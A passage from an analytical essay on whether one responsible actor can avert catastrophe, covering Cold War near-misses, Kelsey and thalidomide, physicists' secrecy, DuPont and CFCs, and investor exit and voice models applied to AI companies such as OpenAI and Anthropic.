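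Other evidence conflicts with this account of the rule. In *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, Drent (2003) compared two books based on interviews with the submariners. According to one, only a special order from the defence minister could release the nuclear torpedo. In the other, an admiral told captains that they could use it if the Americans attacked, though the written orders that one captain later opened at sea matched the stricter version. Ketov remembered the spoken instructions as looser still. In his account, reported by Stricker (2023) in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a vice-admiral told the captains to use the torpedo if the Americans holed the hull or if Moscow ordered it, and advised them to fire first and work out what to do afterwards. A special officer slept beside each torpedo and held the only keys. On another submarine, B-130, this officer told the captain that he could not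 arm the weapon without permission from headquarters.

If the unanimity rule was in force, Arkhipov's refusal alone would have been enough. If the captain had authority to fire, Arkhipov could only try to persuade him. If the torpedo needed an order from Moscow, Savitsky was already ignoring that rule and might have ignored another. Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly* describes an agreement among B-59's three officers to vote on firing, but according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Plokhy does not confirm that they held the vote. The evidence that Arkhipov calmed a frightened captain is much stronger than the evidence that he cast a veto. To persuade Savitsky, Arkhipov needed him to listen and also needed to be right about the facts. On the tower, Arkhipov helped by noticing what the American lights meant.

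Arkhipov also had help. *Seconds from Midnight*, The American Scholar's review of Plokhy's book, gives some of the credit to the blocked hatchway and to an apology that the destroyer *Cony* flashed across the water. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, stresses that Arkhipov was on B-59 by chance, since he could have travelled on any of the four submarines. Orlov thought that an accident with the torpedo, which no officer's conscience could have prevented, was a greater danger than a deliberate launch.

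### A warning officer and a drug reviewer

Early on 26 September 1983, at a time of high tension between the superpowers, Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch and then several more, five missiles in all according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker that received the data, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

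Petrov could not have launched missiles himself. He reported satellite warnings to a higher centre, which checked them against other sensors before the country's leaders made any decision. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its soil, so an unconfirmed satellite alarm would at most have led to a preliminary order that prepared the forces to fire. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, adds that the satellite system was still being tested and that Petrov's interviews varied on several details, such as whether the soldiers watching the screens had influenced him.

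That account overstates how routine the night was. The computer had classified the launches as real, and Petrov contradicted it without knowing how his superiors would react. His judgement was one of several checks. Suppose that four levels of command each accept a false alarm one time in five, independently. All four would accept it 0.16% of the time. If the officer at the lowest level accepted every alarm, this would rise to 0.8%. With these invented numbers, Petrov's caution would have cut the risk by four-fifths, even though the other levels would almost certainly have caught the mistake without him.

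Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used her authority to keep thalidomide off the US market. In September 1960, soon after she joined the agency, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The law then allowed the company to begin selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and declared the application incomplete. She did so again each time Merrell resubmitted it, which restarted the 60-day period. The company complained to her superiors, but they backed her. In November 1961, a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 of them in the United States, where loose rules for clinical trials had let Merrell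 give samples to more than a thousand doctors.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve the drug. She had noticed weak data, and later a report of nerve damage in patients, and she asked what the drug might do to a fetus. These concerns were enough to block it because the company had to prove that the drug was safe. Premise 4 also held, because the people who could have replaced her chose not to. A less persistent reviewer could have let the 60 days run out. In 1962 Congress tightened the law so that a drug needed the FDA's positive approval and could no longer be approved by default when the deadline passed.

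A standing veto also does harm when it blocks or delays good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter law hurt patients more, by keeping medicines from them or delaying them, than it helped. But for a danger as severe as thalidomide, Kelsey's case is the strongest of the three. Her success depended as much on the legislators who created her post as on her own character.

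### Physicists who held back

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others. When German chemists reported in January 1939 that they had split uranium, he saw that a bomb might be possible if the process released enough neutrons. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was likely to look for these neutrons, and suggested that physicists might keep such results out of print.

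Joliot-Curie's team published anyway. Its first paper, in March, showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. In April, the team estimated that each split atom released about 3.5, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Szilard had meanwhile persuaded Enrico Fermi and others in America to hold back their papers, and a colleague cabled Paris to ask the French to join them. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because American newspapers had already reported similar work, and the Americans then published too. At about the same time, German physicists alerted the authorities in Berlin to uranium's military potential.

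Secrecy of this kind fails if one capable laboratory publishes, as in the weakest-link case. Joliot-Curie was no more reckless than other physicists when he refused Szilard's request to withhold results. Open publication was the norm in physics, his rivals might have published first, and Europe was still at peace in early 1939.

He had more success on a narrower question in 1940, when he persuaded his colleagues to withhold Fermi's finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since cost and other doubts also counted against graphite. The wider silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that leading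 American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Joseph Rotblat's later decision to leave the Manhattan Project was purely personal. He had agreed to work on the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and he reached Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. By his own account, published in 1985, he was shocked that March to hear General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and he asked to leave. The authorities let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, and the official reason was worry about his wife in Poland.

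Rotblat is often described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. There is no sign that his departure delayed the project, which employed more than 100,000 people and could easily spare one physicist. The first test took place less than seven months later. Because he had promised to stay silent, others at Los Alamos who had joined out of fear of Hitler did not hear his reasons, and he could not set an example when it could have mattered most. His example has had more effect since. He spent decades organising the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, written after he resigned from OpenAI, Saunders hopes that he would have done as Rotblat did.

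### Renouncing a weapon

A head of state can do much more than a physicist. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, although no rival had offered anything in return. He extended the decision to toxins in early 1970.

The decision was less of a sacrifice than it looks. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, its generals saw little military value in biological weapons, and Nixon's advisers saw that cheap biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries threaten richer ones. A nerve gas accident that killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 had also turned the public against the chemical and biological programmes. Scientists who pressed for the change, such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, could therefore appeal to national interest as well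 as conscience.

Other states formally followed the example by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. The truth emerged only after defectors came forward and the Soviet Union fell, and President Boris Yeltsin conceded it in 1992.

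It is hard to say what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had kept its biological weapons. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the American renunciation was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has suggested that American intelligence encouraged this belief by passing Moscow false reports of a continuing programme. But the Soviet programme also had supporters at home, including ambitious biologists who wanted money for genetics, and they would probably have argued for it whatever Washington did. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so neither side could have proved to a suspicious rival that it was complying.

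Nixon's decision still ended one of the two largest biological weapons programmes, and with it the risk of accidents there. It could not protect anyone from the Soviet programme. If the Soviet institutes had released a contagious agent, American vaccines might have helped.

### Leaving a market

The chemical company DuPont is often cited as a firm whose restraint spread to others. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making them until 1988, fourteen years later.

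| Date | What DuPont did | What had changed outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Promised in advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard | Molina and Rowland had published their theory |
| About 1980 | Wound down its research on substitutes | The United States had banned most CFC spray cans, and pressure for further rules was fading |
| 1986 | Came out in favour of international limits and resumed the research | British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole |
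| 4 March 1988 | Refused a request from three US senators to stop production | 24 countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC use by about 1998 |
| 24 March 1988 | Announced a complete phase-out | A panel led by NASA had found ozone loss over populated parts of the northern hemisphere |

DuPont was still refusing to give up CFCs six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so it did not lead the world into the treaty by giving them up. Its support for limits in 1986 may have mattered more, because it split an industry that had opposed them and made it easier for the American government to push for a treaty. In March 1988, within days of new evidence, the company went beyond its legal duty and raised its promised cut from half to all of its CFCs, much as its 1975 advertisements had said it would. Governments adopted the same goal in 1990.

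DuPont also had clear commercial reasons to act. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Substitutes cost more to make, so hardly anybody would buy them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal, but a global ban would create a market in which a large firm with good chemists could expect to do well. In a 1997 study of the company's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that this is why DuPont came to favour international regulation. DuPont may also have been responding sincerely to the science, and the timing in March 1988 is hard to explain otherwise. But because it could expect to profit, the case is weak evidence about whether a firm will accept a large loss for everyone's sake.

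If DuPont had stopped production alone and its rivals had replaced half of the lost supply, world production would have fallen by only about an eighth. The treaty also solved this problem, by restricting the rivals and limiting trade with countries that did not join.

Violations of the ozone treaty were less dangerous than violations of the ban on biological weapons. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, rose unexpectedly. Scientists detected the rise in air samples, traced much of it to eastern China, and saw it fall again by 2019. The cheating slowed the recovery of the ozone layer slightly, because the damage depends on the total amount released. A hidden weapons laboratory leaves no such trace in the air, and one accident there could cause a disaster.

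### Which cases history keeps

A handful of famous stories can't show how often one actor is enough, but collections of cases are a start. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gathers cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. This is close to the definition of a responsible actor, and it excludes some of the best-known examples. Arkhipov would probably have died in the explosion or the American reply, and Nixon was protecting his own country.

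Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of AI Impacts' case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of geoengineering at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Scientists, ethics boards, regulators and the public held these technologies back over many years, and no single actor's refusal explains the restraint in any of the three cases. This looks more like Yudkowsky's majoritarian strategy than his local one.

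Collections like this start from cases where restraint occurred, so they can't show how often it occurs. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often it does, because a technology that nobody builds leaves little to remember. *Are you really in a race?* (2022), by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, describes cases where people wrongly believed they were in a close race. The scientists of the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, though by 1942 the German army had decided that one could not be ready in time to win the war. Around 1960, American planners feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than they did, until satellite photographs showed that it had about four. Belfield's cases suggest that responsible people often build a dangerous technology because they overestimate a rival. The Soviet biological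 weapons programme is a reason not to rely too heavily on these cases, since the West believed that race had ended when the Soviet Union was speeding up.

People also remember rescues more readily than quiet restraint. All four submarine captains came home without using their nuclear torpedoes, but only B-59 has a celebrated hero. On B-130, the captain had his torpedoes readied during the American pursuit, then told his officers that he had no intention of firing the nuclear one, because the submarine "would go up with it". Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions at sea might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. The B-59 story stayed hidden for more than thirty years, so there may be other rescues that nobody has heard of. There may also be captains who never came close to firing and didn't need anyone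 to stop them.

The most serious gap in the record concerns failures. If a failed rescue led to extinction, no historians would be left to record it, so every history of such crises would contain only successes, however unreliable the rescuers were. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. It is weaker for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a rescue works with probability p, and a failure leaves a fraction r of the historians there would otherwise have been. Among all the historians who might look back on the crisis, a share p/(p + (1 − p)r) would see a successful rescue.

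| Historians left after a failure | Share who see a success, if half of rescues work | Share who see a success, if a tenth of rescues work |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 10% |
| Half | 67% | 18% |
| One in ten | 91% | 53% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a great many people but probably not everyone, so the fact that it didn't happen is some evidence that the safeguards worked. Under this method of counting, it would be no evidence if the war would have killed everyone, as in the last line of the table. Philosophers dispute the method, and some hold that survival should make us more confident that the dangers were small.

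One way around the problem is to study failures that were small enough to leave a full record. On the same day as the scare on B-59, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Nobody in that chain of command stopped them. The crisis stayed under control because President Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb the missile site in reply. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in cold weather and recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, was as competent and stubborn as Kelsey, but his managers could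 approve the launch without his consent.

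## What one investor can change: models, market studies, interviews and cases

Roger Boisjoly's managers could overrule him, but they answered to Morton Thiokol's directors, whom shareholders elected. In principle, a rich and responsible investor might therefore be able to do what an engineer could not. Investors have two main ways to influence a company, which economists call exit and voice, after a 1970 book by Albert Hirschman. Exit means selling the company's shares or refusing to buy them, and voice means using votes or persuasion to change what the company does.

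### What happens when investors sell

Selling a share takes no money from the company, because the buyer replaces the seller as an owner. If selling affects the company at all, it is usually by raising its cost of capital, the return investors demand for financing it. Suppose a share earns $10 a year and sells for $100, a return of 10%. If many holders sell for reasons of conscience, the price may have to fall to $95 before others will buy, which raises the return to about 10.5%. Investors will then expect 10.5% from the company's new projects too, so a project that would earn 10.2% is no longer worth starting. The company either grows more slowly or reforms to win the old holders back.

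*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models what happens when green investors refuse to hold polluters' shares. The remaining investors each carry more of the polluters' risk and want a higher return for it, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter reforms only if that increase hurts it more than cleaning up would. Using realistic numbers, Heinkel and colleagues found that green investors would need to control more than 20% of all funds before even one polluter reformed. Evidence at the time suggested that they controlled at most 10%.

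Later estimates are less hopeful still. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that exit at its present scale hardly affects companies at all. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) set out the calculation in slides for a talk with the same title. The extra cost of capital for the shunned companies, compared with the rest, is approximately

M × V × g/(1 − g) × (1 − ρ²)

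- M is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, about 6% a year.
- V is the shunned companies' share of the stock market, 27%.
- g is the share of invested wealth whose owners refuse to hold them, 2%.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of the shunned companies and those of the rest, 0.93.

The result is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a company that raises $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year. The last term in the formula explains why other buyers reduce the effect so easily. When two groups of shares rise and fall almost together, an investor gives up little by holding more of one and less of the other, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade them.

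The table applies the formula to larger boycotts, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of wealth that takes part | Extra cost of capital, in basis points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 5.5 |
| 33% | 11 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 80% | 88 |

The industry's own highest estimates put responsible investment at about a third of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen think over 80% would have to take part before companies changed their plans much. Heinkel and colleagues' threshold is lower partly because they ask when the first polluter would reform.

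A single investor who sells shares has almost no effect on what companies pay to raise money. Someone who owned a thousandth of the US stock market, worth about $50 billion in 2021, and sold all their shares in dirty companies would add roughly $2,200 a year to the cost of each billion dollars those companies raised.

Evidence from share prices is consistent with these small estimates. Berk and van Binsbergen found that a company's share price rose by 0.24% when it joined a leading index of socially responsible American companies, a rise they could not distinguish from no change. An earlier study of the campaign against apartheid found that divestment had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

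However, managers may not use the cost of capital that an economist would calculate for them. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2025) found that green companies' perceived cost of capital has been a percentage point lower than other companies' since 2016. That gap is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Some energy companies also use a lower rate for their green divisions. No single investor created the gap, and investors may not be the only cause, because governments also became more concerned about the climate around 2016 and managers may have been expecting new laws.

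A large effect could also do harm. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that more expensive capital makes polluting companies considerably more polluting, while cheaper capital hardly changes green ones. One plausible reason is that a company short of money puts off buying cleaner equipment. An AI developer short of money might likewise cut safety research before its next model, since customers pay for the model.

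### What happens when investors vote

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare the two levers in one model. Each company does harm worth h to the world, and can prevent it at a cost of d to its shareholders. An investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ, which is 0 for somebody completely selfish and 1 for somebody who values others' money as much as their own. If the investor owns a fraction s of the company, preventing the harm costs the investor sd and the other shareholders (1 − s)d. The investor votes to prevent it if

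λ[h − (1 − s)d] > sd

Broccardo and colleagues take their example from DuPont, the company that was slow to give up CFCs. In 1984 it had to choose between burning a toxic chemical, PFOA, and releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented harm that researchers later valued at $350 million, but DuPont released it. The Bronfman family then owned about a fifth of the company. Voting for burning would have cost the family $3.8 million and gained everyone else about $335 million, so the family would have favoured it only if λ was above 0.011. Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents, and would have voted for burning even with a λ of one in a billion.

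If most shareholders care even slightly about other people, a binding vote gives the best result for society. This is a problem for the one-actor argument, because an investor with enough shares to decide the matter alone also bears much of the cost. Small shareholders each bear less of it, so they can vote more generously even if they are no more ethical.

Exit demands much more of people. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless the most responsible investors had a λ above 0.04. Even then, the results lag behind the effort. When a fraction μ of investors divest, the number of companies that reform is

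μN − μ(1 − μ)d/k

where N is the number of companies and k measures how large a discount other investors want before they take on extra shares. If d/k is half of N, divestment by a fifth of investors reforms 12% of companies, and divestment by half reforms 37.5%. The more willing the other buyers are, the smaller k is and the fewer companies reform.

Voice achieves nothing if most shareholders are completely selfish, and even a responsible majority can lose its company to a selfish buyer. Suppose a company is worth $100 million dirty and $81 million clean, and its shareholders have voted to make it clean. A bidder offers $90 million. Each small shareholder accepts, because one refusal would not stop the sale and the offer beats the current price. The bidder then makes the company dirty again and gains $10 million. Legal defences against takeovers have made this harder in the United States.

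The model also leaves out rivals who do whatever a reformed company stops doing. For AI, that omission could reverse the answer. Suppose a delay would cost a developer's shareholders $10 billion and spare the world expected harm worth $1 trillion. An owner with a 10% stake would lose $1 billion and should favour the delay if λ is above 0.001. But if rivals would restore 99% of the danger, the delay would spare the world only $10 billion of harm. After the other shareholders' $9 billion loss, everyone else would gain $1 billion, the same amount the owner would lose, so even an owner with a λ of 1 would be indifferent. Investors with identical ethics can therefore vote in opposite ways if they disagree about how much of the danger rivals would restore.

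Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that exit has one advantage their model doesn't include. A shareholder vote makes the news twice at most, while a divestment campaign gets coverage each time somebody famous joins, and it can shame people who don't care about the harm itself. A well-known investor who sells publicly may accomplish more by setting an example than by affecting the share price.

### Three seats at ExxonMobil

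Shareholders can vote on a question or a candidate only after somebody has paid to put it before them. One investor can do this, and so start a change that needs a majority. If it had cost $1 million at DuPont, an investor would have needed a λ of only 0.003 to pay the full amount, provided that the other shareholders were ready to vote the right way.

The best-known attempt came from Engine No. 1, a small investment firm founded in 2020. In 2021 it owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, worth about $40 million, and proposed four candidates for the oil company's twelve-member board. Its case was mostly financial. ExxonMobil had lost $22 billion the year before, and Engine No. 1 argued that the company had invested badly for years and had no credible plan for a world that would use less oil. Three of the four candidates won. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, fund managers that together held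 about a fifth of the shares, each backed at least some of the candidates, as did several large public pension funds.

ExxonMobil made modest changes afterward. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. It also raised its planned spending on low-carbon technology. But in 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, and its oil and gas output rose from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024. In January 2024 it sued two investors to keep a climate proposal off the ballot, and they withdrew the proposal.

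Three directors out of twelve could not order ExxonMobil to produce less oil, and most of the shareholders who elected them had never asked for that. They wanted better returns, and oil provided them after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up prices. Engine No. 1's tiny stake was enough because the large funds already shared its complaint about poor returns. A campaign that asked them to give up money for everybody's safety would have been much harder to win.

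Studies of many companies give mixed evidence on whether investors can influence companies without shareholder proposals or votes against directors. *Influence without Activism* reports that companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares, even though these funds' ownership brought no increase in such proposals or votes. Changes in ownership by other funds had no such effect. By contrast, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds pick companies with better conduct but do not significantly change them, and seldom try to do so through proposals. Both results can be true, since a company's managers may pay more attention to a public pension fund than to a mutual fund whose customers mainly want a clean portfolio. If the first result is right, a responsible investor who sells gives up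 influence that takes no effort to use.

### Paying for what the market will not

If an investor refuses to finance a profitable project, somebody else usually will. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore recommend financing worthwhile projects that will lose money and that nobody else would fund.

In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) model when responsible investors change what a company produces. An entrepreneur can use a dirty production method or a clean one that costs more, and ordinary investors will finance either as long as they get a normal return. If dirty production earns a profit of 10 per unit and does harm worth 8, its net value to society is 2. If clean production earns 6 and does no harm, its net value is 6, but a selfish entrepreneur with enough capital still chooses the dirty method.

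A fund that counts only the harm done by companies in its own portfolio changes nothing here, because it buys shares in companies that would have been clean anyway. To have an effect, the fund must count the harm that would occur if it did not invest, and accept a loss. In the example, preventing harm worth 8 requires the fund to make up the 4 that the entrepreneur gives up, so it will pay only if it gives that harm at least half its full weight. A very dirty company can therefore be the best investment, as long as the money changes what the company does.

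Oehmke and Opp describe two contracts that would achieve this. In one, the responsible fund pays a premium for voting shares that control the choice of technology, while ordinary investors buy non-voting shares at the normal price. In the other, the fund buys a bond whose terms specify the clean method. Either way, the fund pays for control over one decision, which is worth more than a general promise to behave well.

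Oddly, companies short of capital do more clean production in the model when ordinary investors are present alongside the responsible fund. Because ordinary investors would finance the dirty method, the outcome without the fund is worse, so the fund will pay more to prevent it. In AI, this would reward a developer who could credibly threaten to be reckless.

### Shareholders and AI

Institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, have begun to ask what they could do about AI. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia, and most worked in stewardship teams, which vote clients' shares and talk to companies on the clients' behalf. The roundtables covered which aims and actions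 investors could pursue, and what support they would need.

These people's job is to use voice, so they probably favor it more than most investors do. They also work mainly with public equities, shares that trade on stock exchanges, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any in April 2026. A stewardship team could influence those two only through listed companies that had invested in them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet.

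Investors in listed companies can question the board, vote on its members and put proposals to other shareholders. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counts 18 proposals about AI that came to a vote in 2025. Eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five won more than 30%. According to Sodali's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI*, such proposals have attracted nearly twice as much support as comparable proposals on environmental and social matters, but none has yet succeeded.

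At some of the most important companies, no outside investor could change the result of a vote. The founders of Alphabet hold just over half of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds well over half of Meta's, so they can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Shareholder proposals in the United States are also usually advisory, whereas Broccardo and colleagues assume that votes are binding. Investors' demands are also mild compared with the danger. Sodali lists directors who understand AI, a formal policy on its responsible use, a place for it in risk management, and fuller disclosure, and a company could meet all of these while racing towards superintelligence.

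*Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that institutional investors have legal, ethical, economic and political grounds for managing global risks, and suggests investor campaigns against dangerous uses of technologies that can both help and harm. The pension investor Railpen calls itself a "universal owner", meaning that it holds a slice of the whole economy. Such an owner cannot protect itself from a disaster by selling one company's shares, because the disaster would damage the rest of its portfolio too. Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* concludes that long-term investors must address AI's risks. Yet investors were largely absent when governments met at the United Nations for a dialogue on AI governance, according to PRI, a UN-backed network for responsible investment.

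Investors who care mainly about returns seem unworried about human extinction. In September 2026, after people at Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reported that an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors cared. An analyst at Bloomberg suggested that the warnings might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. One investment chief worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

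This indifference makes some financial sense, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that a company's liability is effectively limited to what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $16 trillion in damage, one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. The expected damage is $160 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion, so they have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the company that caused the damage can't, which would give each of them a reason to watch its rivals. Like Tan's proposed liability, this could work only for disasters that people survive.

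### Jaan Tallinn's early money

A new company has fewer potential funders than a giant one, so an early investor should have more influence. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, twice tried to gain influence this way. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Soon after DeepMind was founded in 2010, he invested in it and joined its board. He hoped to follow progress from the inside, speak up for safety and take the place of investors who cared only about profit.

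His position at DeepMind lasted until Google bought the company in 2014. The founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. They later spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. An early investor's influence is hard to preserve when a company is sold, unless the contract of sale protects it.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. The founders had left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, so he was backing people who already shared his concern. By 2023 he had doubts about the strategy. He told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic also meant proliferation, and he was not sure anybody should be doing such dangerous work. He has also given tens of millions of dollars to research and advocacy on AI risk, partly from his investment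 profits.

Other people with the same worries refused to invest. One researcher turned down a place in an early round because he didn't want to signal that another AI company was a good idea, or that he trusted its leaders to be careful enough. He had considered whether Anthropic wanted cautious investors to hold it accountable. But as he recalled the terms, small investors would have pooled their money in a vehicle whose manager cast all the votes, so he would have had no vote.

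A defender of investing replied that one person's money was trivial beside the rest of the funding, so withholding it changed nothing, and that an investor could still criticise the company in public. Critics answered that early money was much harder to replace than later money, and that the support of safety-minded people helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, who account for much of its value. They added that an investor who criticises a company may be shut out of its next funding round, and that somebody with a fortune in its shares has a strong motive to oppose any regulation that would lower the share price.

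Both sides have to accept that Tallinn's influence and his share of the blame depend on whether other investors would have supplied the money anyway. If they would have, he did little to speed up AI, but he also had little to bargain with. If they wouldn't have, he had real bargaining power, but he shares responsibility for the existence of another frontier developer. An investor therefore can't consistently claim that the company needed his money to be safe but would have grown just as much without it.

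The bargaining power didn't last in either case. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its associates put about $500 million into Anthropic for non-voting shares. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round, over a hundred times the amount raised in the round Tallinn led. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars without getting board seats. There is little public evidence that any outside investor made Anthropic more careful than its founders already wanted it to be. The money mattered because it let those founders build a company. Whether that lowered the danger depends on how the company and its rivals have behaved since.

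### A board with full control

OpenAI's structure gave a few people much more formal power than Tallinn ever had. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision just before the public did.

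Hardly anyone disputed the directors' legal right to do this, but their decision was soon reversed. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted for the removal. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. The staff had money at stake too, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. Within five days, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

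OpenAI's directors named a new chief executive and meant the company to carry on. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Some people mistakenly remember this as an attempt to shut OpenAI down for safety reasons, possibly because one director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives during the crisis that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

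A board that did want to stop a dangerous project would face the same difficulty. OpenAI's directors controlled the company but not its employees' knowledge, and a richer company was ready to hire nearly all of them. Google's owners could replace Hassabis, but at OpenAI the staff and investors in effect replaced the directors. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. A board that had clear evidence of danger and was willing to publish it might have kept more of the staff on its side.

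### The founders' share at Anthropic

Anthropic's plan for selling shares to the public gives outsiders even less say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangement in the company's filing of 26 October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company, so they can outvote all public shareholders combined. The founders' control ends only after fewer than three of them have been left in the holding company for 90 days.

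This rules out a campaign like Engine No. 1's, whether it demands more caution or less. It also prevents a selfish bidder from buying out a responsible majority. The structure makes sense if the founders are more responsible than the stock market, and Axios' interviews give little reason to think the market would be cautious. If the founders are wrong or become reckless, no outside investor can outvote them.

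The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their vote. By Broccardo and colleagues' reasoning, this should make caution easier for them. Suppose they together own 10% of the company. A delay that cost the company $10 billion would cost them $1 billion, but only $200 million once they had given away 80% of their shares. The effect is weaker if they care about the charities that receive the shares, because those charities would bear the other $800 million.

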